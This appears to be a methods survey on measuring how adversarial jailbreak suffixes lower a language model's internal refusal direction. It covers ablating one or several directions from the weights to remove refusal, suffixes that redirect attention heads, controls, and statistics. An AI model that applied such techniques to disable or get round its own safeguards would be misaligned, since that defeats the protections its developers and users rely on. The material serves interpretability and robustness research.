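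$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference in means. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, the direction gives less weight to features that vary a lot within each class and moves towards the classical discriminant. Under idealised assumptions (Gaussian classes with the same covariance), a logistic probe has the same direction as the classical discriminant.

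The direction that best detects refusal can be a worse direction for steering. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first holds the refusal signal plus background noise and the second holds only the same noise. The classes differ only in the first number, so the difference in means points along $(1, 0)$. The best detector is close to $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. But steering along $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with refusal.

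Sadeghi and Becker tested this family of directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. To compare steering, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means in all six combinations of model and concept. The best truthfulness detector had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, but for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

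They did not test refusal. If the pattern holds there, it is a problem for anyone who computes a refusal component from a difference in means, because they are using a direction chosen for its effect on behaviour as a detector, and it is less good at detecting. The pattern isn't universal, though. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found it in Llama-3.1 8B for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but found the reverse for sycophancy, which they attributed partly to the data. *How Language Models Choose Sides* also reports a reversal, in which the difference in means gave the best separation but scored only 0.156 at steering, against 0.530 for an average of four logistic probes. An experimenter therefore has to test the direction rather than rely on the method used to compute it.

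Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for the direction by gradient descent. The three parts of their loss train the vector to produce a refusal when added on harmless prompts, produce an answer when ablated on harmful prompts, and leave the output unchanged when ablated on harmless prompts. On held-out requests, ablating the resulting direction got past refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average. Because the direction is trained to pass the addition and removal tests, it is almost guaranteed to pass them on its training prompts, so only the results on new prompts count. It also isn't fully independent of the difference in means, which Wollschläger and colleagues used to generate the target texts.

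Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, kept differences in means as the candidates and changed how to choose among them. Arditi and colleagues chose using the tokens that usually open a refusal, which works badly if a model refuses in unusual words. COSMIC compares average activations instead. Let $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$ be the averages for harmless and harmful prompts, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_+$ the harmless average with a candidate added, and $\bar{\mathbf{b}}_-$ the harmful average with it ablated. The method picks the candidate with the highest

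$$\cos(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_+, \bar{\mathbf{b}}) + \cos(\bar{\mathbf{a}}, \bar{\mathbf{b}}_-)$$

It computes these in the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless activations are least alike. Across eight models, directions chosen this way were generally competitive with those chosen by refusal tokens, and the method also worked on models manipulated into refusing everything. However, the score measures only resemblance, and a candidate could make harmful prompts look like harmless ones inside the model without making the model answer them. Siu and colleagues therefore also checked behaviour on 512 harmful and 512 harmless test prompts.

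Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, fits a linear classifier, projects out the direction it used, and repeats on what remains until no linear classifier beats chance. The number of rounds gives a rough idea of how widely the information is spread. The later directions are usually weak, so one of them alone would be a poor choice for measuring an attack.

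### Harmfulness or refusal

In ordinary test sets, the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses, so a direction estimated from them could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. In Llama-2 7B, the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model represents the two properties separately, because activations at different positions differ for many reasons.

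Stronger evidence comes from a test in which each request was followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the correct reply to a harmless request sounded like a refusal. For harmless requests, pushing Qwen2 7B along the harmfulness direction changed its reply from "No" to "Certainly", as expected if the model now took the request to be harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No".

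This shows that the directions do different things. It is less convincing as evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because a push towards refusal words favours "No" regardless of that judgement and could hide a change in it. The directions' effects also overlap. On harmless requests to Llama-3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer produced refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction produced them 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

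An attack could lower either property, so it makes sense to measure both, each at its own position. A suffix cannot change a harmfulness reading taken at the last token of the original request. For suffix attacks, the experimenter has to take the reading at the last token of the suffix and compare it with the reading when the suffix is random text.

### Wording or content

A direction might also respond to words that are common in harmful prompts. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models. Chance is 0.5, so the probes were now ranking most harmless prompts above the malicious ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also reports that harmfulness probes do poorly on new kinds of data, and attributes this to surface patterns and trigger words.

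These results are a serious warning about the separation test, because a direction can pass it by counting keywords. Models may still represent more than keywords. Deleting the most telling words also deletes some of the content, and a probe can rely on words even when the model has a better representation elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues' finding that requests group by harmfulness at their last token is evidence that models do represent more. Many of the harmless requests that the models wrongly refused contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill the lights in a room. A keyword counter would have grouped these requests with the harmful ones.

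The practical remedy is to match the prompts. Winninger used 720 pairs in several languages. Each pair had a harmful request and a harmless one with a similar topic and structure, such as breaking into a database and securing one. Matching can't remove every difference in vocabulary, but it leaves fewer that could affect the direction.

### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues could stop refusal in 13 models by ablating one direction in each. Wollschläger and colleagues then asked whether it was the only direction that would do. They searched for sets of perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ such that every direction in the cone

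$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

controls refusal. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone got worse as the dimension grew.

Perpendicular directions can still be part of one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore required that ablating one direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that met this condition and affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of these together worked better than ablating the difference in means.

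A search through thousands of dimensions might find vectors that change the output but that no prompt ever activates. To check for this, the team ran a suffix attack with an added loss term for lowering the activation along one of the independent directions. The suffixes lowered it substantially and succeeded 36% of the time. Text can therefore change the activation along this direction, but the loss also rewarded an affirmative opening, so the result doesn't show that lowering the activation caused the successes.

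Winninger (July 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on one direction. He removed directions from the weights of Qwen3 models and measured attack success on ordinary harmful requests. His own method uses a non-linear classifier and takes the several directions along which the classifier's prediction changes fastest.

| Model | Difference in means | Wollschläger and colleagues' method, one direction | Winninger's method, one direction | Winninger's method, five directions |
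|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.06 | Not run | 0.06 | 0.19 |

In the 8B model, no single direction scored above 0.23, whichever method found it, while five directions reached 0.73. In the 14B model, even five were not enough. Completely removing the difference in means barely affects refusal in either model, so if an attack targets only that direction, the experimenter would learn very little from measuring how far a suffix lowers that component.

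Some evidence still supports using a single direction. When Winninger ablated every direction except the first, the effect fell sharply, so the first direction still mattered most. Steering along the third, fourth and fifth directions in the 8B model produced little or no refusal, which makes it doubtful that they represent refusal in the same sense. He also chose which layers to edit by how well a classifier separated the prompts there, and ablating one direction might have more effect if the layers were chosen by the model's behaviour instead. Model size alone can't explain his results, because Siu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B responded strongly to removing a single direction. Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may give them more chances to refuse, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

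Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests that the number of directions depends on how developers train refusals. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in much the same way. He measures the spread of the openings by

$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of training refusals that start with token $k$. It equals 1 if all of them start alike and 5 if five openings are equally common. In fine-tuning experiments with more varied openings, ablating one direction worked less well. That would explain why models differ, but the experiments used a single model of one billion parameters.

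Models differ in whether a single direction controls refusal, so the experimenter has to run the removal test on the model under attack. If the test shows that one direction does control refusal, the activations' component along that direction is a reasonable thing to measure. Otherwise, the experimenter needs several directions or a different target.

### Scoring an attack with a second direction

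A direction that passes all three tests is a good measure on ordinary prompts. The attack, however, will search for whatever lowers the reading along that direction, and will produce activations that no ordinary prompt produces. Optimising against the reading in this way can stop it from tracking the feature it was meant to measure.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* shows this happening when the search changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The experimenters trained models to lower the score of a fixed harmfulness probe. The models still produced mostly harmful text, but their activations moved to the other side of the probe's boundary. The harmful feature was still linearly encoded, so a newly fitted probe could have found it. A suffix can change the activations in fewer ways than new weights can, but the search for one puts the same pressure on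 the probe's score.

An example with two numbers shows how this can happen with a suffix. The first number is the signal that the model uses to refuse, and the second reflects the formality of the wording. In one collection of prompts, harmless requests average $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones, which happen to be more formal, average $(4, 3)$. The difference in means gives the unit direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the attack optimises against it. A second experimenter trains a logistic probe on other prompts, matched for formality, and gets $(1, 0)$. Formality then turns out to be much easier for the suffix search to change than refusal.

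| | Activation | Optimised reading | Independent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the suffix | $(4, 3)$ | 5 | 4 |
| With the suffix | $(3.9, -5.2)$ | 0 | 3.9 |

The attack has removed refusal completely by the first reading but only 2.5% of it by the second, in which case the model will almost certainly still refuse.

The second direction must come from different prompts and a different method. A difference in means estimated from a fresh sample of the same collection would again be near $(0.8, 0.6)$, because harmful requests are more formal throughout that collection. A logistic probe fitted on the original prompts could also pick up formality, since formality helps separate the harmful requests from the others. Changing both the prompts and the method reduces the errors that the two estimates share. The experimenter must also keep the second direction out of the search entirely. If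 they use it even to choose the best of 50 finished suffixes, they have begun to optimise against it.

An unchanged second reading is informative only if moving the activation along the first direction would have changed it. When the cosine between the two directions is $k$, an attack that moves the activation purely along the first direction and lowers that reading by $d$ also lowers the second by $kd$. In the example, $k$ is 0.8 and $d$ is 5, so such an attack would have lowered the independent reading by 4, but it fell by only 0.1. The comparison is much less informative when the cosine is smaller. Galeone and colleagues had two directions that both separated real from invented things almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was 0.11. If an attack lowered one of those readings by 5, we would expect the other to fall by only 0.55, which an experimenter could easily mistake for no change.

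## Measuring the change on held-out prompts

Once a direction has passed its tests on the model under attack, it can be used to measure the attack's effect on prompts that the search never used. The measurement compares averages. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the prompts, the controls and where to read the activations, because a mistake in any of these can make an effect appear where there is none.

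### Dividing the prompts

The experiment needs four separate sets of prompts: one to estimate the direction, one for the attack's search, one for choosing settings, and one for the final measurement. The experimenter fixes all settings before using the final set, including which layer to read and, if the search produced several suffixes, which to keep. If someone uses the final prompts to pick the best of 50 suffixes, the chosen suffix will look better than it is, just as the lowest training loss did in the earlier example with 1,000 useless suffixes.

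Training and held-out prompts can overlap even when they come from different published collections, because the collections reuse each other's prompts. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) took 18% of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues released with their attack, and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. If a suffix is optimised on AdvBench and tested on JailbreakBench, the test may therefore include some of its training prompts.

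Drawing training and test prompts from one collection has a similar problem. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts are slight variations of a single request. A random sample of 25 training prompts has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 24, and 100 test prompts from the same collection would include four or five others on average.

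Arditi and colleagues filtered their sets so that no instruction appeared in more than one. This is the minimum precaution, and near-duplicates are harder to remove. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that screens prompts for attacks, reports a 21.3% overlap between its training data and the test prompts of one safety dataset, even after a removal procedure. The overlap included 176 word-for-word matches in a set of 1,964 prompts. A stricter rule removed too many harmless examples that shared a topic with others.

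Comparing strings also misses paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for them with embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Among the closest pairs of test questions and training texts, the share of true duplicates rose from near zero at the lower similarities to between 60% and 85% above a cosine similarity of 0.8. Those tests included programming problems, so the same threshold can't be assumed to work for harmful requests. It makes more sense to rank the pairs by similarity and have someone read the closest ones.

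The experimenter can delete near-duplicates, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) did by randomly removing one question for every duplicate it detected. But removing all the duplicates from some datasets required very aggressive filtering. With only a few hundred prompts to start from, it is better to group the near-duplicates and assign each group to one set, which keeps all the prompts. A harmful request and its topic-matched harmless counterpart also belong in the same group, since they resemble each other by design.

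It also helps to drop harmful test prompts that the model is more likely to answer than refuse even without the attack, because the attack can't suppress a refusal that wouldn't have happened. Arditi and colleagues did this using the log-odds of a refusal opening, and also dropped harmless prompts that the model was more likely to refuse. The results then apply only to prompts that the model refuses, which are usually the ones people want to know about. The filter must use only the clean run, because dropping prompts according to how the attack affects them would bias the result.

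### What to run

Each held-out prompt goes through the model several times, with the same template and system prompt every time.

| Prompt | Suffix | What the run contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | The refusal component before any attack |
| Harmful | Random, of equal length | The effect of adding any text at all |
| Harmful | Attack | The effect of adding this text |
| Harmless | None | The usual component for requests the model answers |
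| Harmless | Attack | Whether the suffix also lowers the component when there is nothing to refuse |

The random suffix is necessary because a suffix can lower the cosine without stopping the model from refusing, as Le magicien quantique's repeated letter did. A new random suffix for each prompt is better than one used throughout, because a single random string may have an effect of its own. Using several per prompt is better still, since averaging them reduces noise in the comparison. The random and adversarial suffixes should have the same number of tokens, counted after each is joined to the prompt, because joining two strings can change how the tokenizer splits them.

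A random suffix controls for length but not for the choice of tokens. The search may select mostly tokens of a certain kind, such as fragments of code, and these might lower the component in any order. A second control is to shuffle the tokens of the attack suffix. If the shuffled suffix lowers the component as much as the original, the particular sequence matters less than the kind of tokens in it.

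The harmless prompts set the scale for the other results, so they too should match the harmful ones in topic. Chao and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each of their 100 harmful requests. They acknowledge that some are borderline and that developers might disagree about whether a model should refuse them. The refusal filter removes any that the model being tested refuses.

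### Which token and which layers

A suffix inserted between the request and the template tokens that follow shifts those template tokens to later positions. If a clean prompt is 30 tokens long and the suffix adds 20, the last template token moves from position 30 to position 50. Code that reads position 30 in both runs would compare a template token with part of the suffix. Counting positions from the end of the prompt avoids this.

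The change should be measured at the token that the direction came from, which is not always the last. The template tokens are also a sensible place to look for an attack's effect. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that suffixes from Zou and colleagues' search work mainly through the few tokens just before the model's reply.

The request's activations provide a check on the code that needs no extra runs. Because the request comes before the suffix, its activations must be the same in all three harmful runs, apart from rounding. If they differ, either the code has misaligned the runs or the tokenizer has merged the end of the request with the start of the suffix.

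The main result should come from one layer, chosen in advance, but the experimenter should report the refusal component at every layer. Measuring only one layer would not show whether later layers restored the component. Reporting every layer also removes the temptation to pick the layer with the largest effect afterwards. Suppose an attack has no effect at any of 32 layers, and the average change at each layer has a standard error of 0.4. If the layers were independent, the largest of the 32 averages would be about 0.8 by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always makes the attack look more effective than it is.

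These curves can use a separate direction for each layer or a single direction for all layers, though a single direction may not mean the same thing at every layer. If the two sets of curves disagree, the experimenter should show both.

### The experiment on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues ran a small experiment in 2024 that had most of these design features. They found one suffix that reliably got past refusal in Qwen 1.8B Chat, and took 128 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench and the HarmBench test set that the model refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the attack suffix, and with a freshly sampled random suffix of the same length. As a baseline, they used 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca that the model did not refuse. They computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the last token's activation at each layer.

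The cosine was very high for the harmful instructions and stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. Across well over a hundred prompts, the attack suffix lowered it sharply, to values close to those of the harmless instructions.

They next asked which parts of the model were responsible. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the refusal component is also a sum, with one term for each part of the model that has written to it:

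$$c\left(\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}\right) = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}_i^{(1)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l-1}\left(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{a}_i^{(k)} + \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{m}_i^{(k)}\right)$$

Each attention term $\mathbf{a}$ is the sum of the outputs of the heads in that layer, so projecting a head's output onto the direction gives that head's share of the refusal component. This method is called direct feature attribution. Arditi and colleagues picked the eight heads with the largest shares on harmful instructions. The attack suffix greatly reduced these heads' output along the direction, compared with both no suffix and random suffixes.

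The attack suffix also changed what the heads attended to at the last token. They normally attend to the harmful instruction, but they shifted to the attack suffix when it was added, and attended to it much more than to a random suffix. This suggests that the instruction's tokens still contain the harmful content, but the heads that would carry it to the last token are attending to the suffix instead. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* later found the same kind of shift, and found that it was stronger for suffixes that worked on more requests.

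The random-suffix control also matters for the result about the heads. Arditi and colleagues chose the eight heads with the largest shares without a suffix, and anything chosen for being extreme tends to look less extreme when conditions change. That decline would also appear with random suffixes, so the selection can't explain the difference between random and adversarial suffixes.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment covers only one model and one suffix, and they do not claim to fully explain the mechanism. They chose the suffix because it worked, so the experiment can show that a successful suffix may suppress the direction, but not how often suffixes do so. The harmless instructions served only as a baseline, so the results don't show how the suffix affects prompts the model would have answered anyway. The attribution counts only what each head writes directly and leaves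 out any effect it has through later layers.

Arditi and colleagues also note that, by contrast, adversarial suffixes in earlier work did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if harmfulness and refusal are partly separate features, as Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest.

### Suffix push and orthogonal shift

A suffix changes the whole activation, and the refusal component is only one part of it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* splits the change into two quantities. Let $\mathbf{a}_p$ be the activation for prompt $p$ alone, and $\mathbf{a}_{ps}$ the activation for the same prompt with suffix $s$, both at the same layer and template token. The suffix push is the fall in the refusal component:

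$$\text{push}_{ps} = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{a}_p - \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{a}_{ps}$$

The orthogonal shift is the length of whatever change remains after removing the part along the refusal direction:

$$\text{shift}_{ps} = \left\lVert \left(I - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\right)\left(\mathbf{a}_{ps} - \mathbf{a}_p\right) \right\rVert$$

If the refusal direction is the first axis and a suffix changes the activation from $(3, 4)$ to $(1, 7)$, the push is 2 and the orthogonal shift is 3. A positive push means the suffix moved the activation away from refusal. The paper defines the push using the refusal vector at its original length, so every value is multiplied by that length. This doesn't affect comparisons within one model, but the raw values can't be compared between models.

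The orthogonal shift will nearly always be much larger than the push because there are so many other directions to move in. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random change of length 20 has a typical component of $20/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.3$ along any chosen direction. If the orthogonal shift is 20, a push of 0.3 is therefore about what a random change would produce, while a push of 5 is far larger than chance would explain. Real text doesn't move activations equally in all directions, so random suffixes give a better baseline than this formula.

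The orthogonal shift is measured as a length, which can't be negative, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel when averaged. Two suffixes that move an activation by 3 units in opposite directions have an average shift of 3, although their average effect is zero. Random suffixes will therefore have a large orthogonal shift as well. The evidence about the attack is how far its shift exceeds that of random suffixes, and whether it moves activations in the same direction across prompts.

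### Projection or cosine

The suffix push uses the activation's projection onto the refusal direction, whereas Arditi and colleagues plotted the cosine between the two. These measures give different results when a suffix changes the activation's length. If a suffix doubles the length from 40 to 80 and leaves the refusal component at 8, the cosine falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The suffix then appears to have removed half of the refusal signal, even though the projection hasn't changed.

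It would be easy to conclude that the projection is right and the cosine misleading, but the way transformers read the residual stream complicates this. In most current models, each attention block and each small network first rescales the vector to a standard length. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{g} \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

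where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\mathbf{g}$ is a list of learned weights and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If we ignore the weights, the refusal component after rescaling is $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 12.8 for the shorter activation and 6.4 for the longer one. The next layer really does receive half as much of the refusal signal, even though the amount stored in the residual stream has not changed.

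The projection measures how much of the refusal signal the model adds to the activations, and the cosine measures roughly how much of it reaches the next layer. If both fall, the suffix has reduced the signal. If only the cosine falls, the suffix has diluted the signal by adding other material. Dilution may still weaken refusal, but through a different mechanism. The cosine is only approximate because the learned weights stretch some dimensions more than others. But it is easier to compare across layers, because activations usually get longer with depth, so a projection of 8 can be large at one layer and small at another.

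In the Qwen experiment, the cosine could have fallen because the activations had larger norms. But the eight heads' outputs also had much smaller projections onto the refusal direction, so larger norms are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports both the cosine and the projection for prompts without a suffix.

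### A worked example

Suppose that an experimenter has followed these steps with one suffix, 100 held-out harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and gets these average refusal components at the chosen layer:

| Condition | Mean refusal component |
|---|---|
| Harmful, no suffix | 8.0 |
| Harmful, random suffix | 7.4 |
| Harmful, attack suffix | 5.0 |
| Harmless, no suffix | 2.0 |

The suffix push is $8.0 - 5.0 = 3.0$, but a random suffix has a push of 0.6, so the effect beyond the control is 2.4. To judge whether that is large, we can compare it with the gap between harmful and harmless prompts:

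$$\frac{7.4 - 5.0}{8.0 - 2.0} = \frac{2.4}{6.0} = 40\%$$

The attack has moved harmful prompts 40% of the way to where harmless ones sit. Without the control the figure would have been 50%.

The next question is how precise this is. For each prompt, the experimenter subtracts the component under the attack from the component with the random suffix. Suppose that these 100 differences have a standard deviation of 4.0. The standard error of their mean is $4.0/\sqrt{100} = 0.4$, and the 95% confidence interval is

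$$2.4 \pm 1.98 \times 0.4 \approx 1.6 \text{ to } 3.2$$

or about 27% to 53% of the gap. This treats the gap of 6.0 as exact. To include the uncertainty in the gap as well, the experimenter can resample both sets of prompts many times and recompute the percentage each time.

Using the difference for each prompt makes the interval narrower. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this whenever the same items appear in several conditions, because it cancels the variation between items. Suppose the components have a standard deviation of 5 across prompts in each condition and a correlation of 0.68 between the two conditions. The standard deviation of the differences is then $\sqrt{25 + 25 - 2 \times 0.68 \times 25} = 4.0$, as above. If the experimenter treated the two conditions as separate samples, the standard error would be 0.71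 instead of 0.4, and the interval would run from about 17% to 63%.

The differences also vary a lot between prompts. If they are roughly normal with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 4.0, the component is higher under the attack than with the random suffix on 27% of prompts. Some of this variation comes from which random suffix each prompt happened to get, but a plot of all 100 differences would show whether the attack has a moderate effect on most prompts or a large effect on a few.

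Suppose that the clean and random-suffix averages on the training prompts are again 8.0 and 7.4, but that the attack lowers the component to 2.6. The effect beyond the control is then 4.8, or 80% of the gap. The effect on held-out prompts was 40% of the gap, so half of the training effect generalises. The other half depends on something particular to the prompts used in the search. Even if the training figure is exact, the interval for the held-out effect means that the share that generalises could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

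Near-duplicates of training prompts in the held-out set make the attack seem to generalise better than it does. If a fifth of the held-out prompts were close copies and showed the full 80% effect, while the rest showed 40%, the overall result would be $0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 48\%$.

The last condition, harmless prompts with the attack suffix, shows whether the suffix also lowers the component on harmless prompts. Suppose the harmless average falls from 2.0 to $-1.0$, the same drop of 3.0 as on harmful prompts. The gap between the two is still 6.0, and the model separates them along this direction just as well as before. If the harmless average instead stays at 2.0, the gap shrinks to 3.0, and the suffix has specifically made harmful prompts look more like harmless ones. Either change might stop a refusal. If the model refuses whenever the component is above some fixed level,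 a fall across all prompts is enough. If the model compares the component with other features of the same prompt, such a fall may not be enough.

### Sampling suffixes as well as prompts

The interval of 27% to 53% shows how much the result for this one suffix might change with another 100 prompts of the same kind. It doesn't cover variation between suffixes. A search with a different random seed would usually produce a different suffix, whose effect could be much weaker or much stronger. Any claim about the attack method, rather than about one suffix, therefore needs a sample of suffixes from separate runs. The training prompts should vary too, because suffixes trained on the same 25 prompts also share any effects peculiar to those prompts.

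Suppose that the experimenter makes 10 suffixes and tests each of them on the same 100 prompts. That gives 1,000 differences, but they are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. A prompt that responds strongly to one suffix probably responds strongly to others, and a weak suffix is weak on most prompts. A mixed-effects model represents both kinds of similarity. In its simplest form, the difference $d_{ps}$ for prompt $p$ and suffix $s$ is

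$$d_{ps} = \mu + u_p + v_s + \varepsilon_{ps}$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $u_p$ is how much more or less than average prompt $p$ responds, $v_s$ is how much stronger or weaker than average suffix $s$ is, and $\varepsilon_{ps}$ is what remains. The model treats the prompts and suffixes as random draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. With $P$ prompts and $S$ suffixes, the standard error of the average effect is

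$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{PS}}$$

In the same example, let the variance between prompts be 12, the variance between suffixes 4 and the remaining variance 4. For any single suffix, the variance of the differences across prompts is the between-prompt variance plus the remaining variance, $12 + 4 = 16$, which gives the earlier standard deviation of 4.0.

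| Suffixes | Prompts | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.45 |

With one suffix, the standard error for the method's average effect is 2.04, about five times the 0.4 for that suffix's own effect. An effect of 2.4 would then be compatible with a method that does nothing on average. With 10 suffixes, going from 100 prompts to 1,000 barely reduces the standard error, but adding 40 more suffixes makes it clearly smaller. Treating the 1,000 differences from 10 suffixes and 100 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.14, about a fifth of the correct value.

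An experimenter with a single suffix can't estimate the variance between suffixes, so they would see 0.4 instead of the 2.04 in the first row, and the result would look misleadingly precise. This is the main statistical weakness of a design like the one used on Qwen 1.8B, however many instructions it includes.

Psycholinguists have long used such models because they face the same problem, with each person reading many sentences and many people reading each sentence. *DEPART* (2026), which compares language models across languages, describes the approach as standard in that field and notes that earlier work recommends it for evaluating language models. It also points out that with only one observation in each cell, a model can't separate a genuine interaction from noise. That limit applies here if each suffix is tested on each prompt only once, because $\varepsilon_{ps}$ then mixes the specific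 effect of this suffix on this prompt with chance variation from the random control. Using several random suffixes for each prompt would make it possible to estimate how much of $\varepsilon_{ps}$ comes from that chance variation.

The largest study of suffixes so far, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, shows how to set this up when many suffixes are built on the same prompt. For each of four models, it reports on 100 suffixes for each of 100 JailbreakBench prompts, made by changing the random seed. Excluding tests of a suffix on the prompt it was built on left 990,000 observations per model. The analysis had one random term for the prompt under test and another for the suffix, with suffixes grouped by the prompt they were built on, because suffixes built on the same prompt have more in common than those built on different ones. The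 outcome was success or failure instead of a number, so the statistical model predicted the log-odds of success, but the random terms served the same purpose.

One analysis in the same study tested whether similarity in meaning between two prompts predicted success. Similarity alone accounted for less than 5% of the variation, while similarity and the random terms for prompts and suffixes together accounted for between 61% and 79%. Most of the explained variation therefore came from which prompt and which suffix were involved, and an analysis that ignored this would have greatly overstated its precision.

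Prompts can also come in clusters, such as several requests on one topic. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns against including a term for the cluster only, because the term for the individual question captures the pairing between conditions, which is the source of the gain in precision. An experimenter with clustered prompts therefore needs one term for the topic and another for the prompt within it.

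Some researchers will prefer to model the refusal components themselves, with the condition as a predictor, instead of the differences. A random intercept for each prompt is then not enough, because it lets the baseline vary between prompts but not the effect of the attack. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises adding random slopes when the condition varies within items, unless the model then fails to converge. A random slope lets the effect of the attack vary between prompts, as $u_p$ already does in the model of differences.

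Many attacks generate multiple suffixes and keep the best, and an attacker would care about that suffix rather than the average one. The experimenter therefore samples the complete procedure, repeating the search and selection several times from the start. Each repetition selects its best suffix on the prompts reserved for settings, and that suffix counts as one draw. Ten draws, each selected from 50 suffixes, require 500 suffixes, and the compute this takes helps explain why so many results rest on a single suffix.

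## Which attacks have been found to lower the refusal component

Several groups have measured the refusal component under attack, in one case for tens of thousands of suffixes. Hardly any of these attacks targeted the component. The suffixes in the largest study came from a search for suffixes that make the model begin its reply affirmatively, and people or other language models wrote most of the other attacks. The measurements are more trustworthy in one respect, because no search was optimizing the measured value directly, but for the same reason they are only indirect evidence about activation objectives. Yu and colleagues have proposed that attacks in general work by removing the refusal feature, but the measurements support a narrower claim.

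### Ten thousand suffixes per model

The largest study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, covers Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.2 1B, with 10,000 suffixes and 990,000 prompt-suffix pairs for each. For every pair the researchers recorded whether the attack succeeded, the prompt's refusal component before any suffix ($c_p$), the suffix push and the orthogonal shift. They then fitted

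$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_p + \beta_2\,\text{push}_{ps} + \beta_3\,\text{shift}_{ps} + (\text{pairwise products}) + u_p + v_s$$

where $P$ is the probability of success, and $u_p$ and $v_s$ are the random terms for prompts and suffixes. They first rescaled every quantity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation.

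| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Starting refusal component | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
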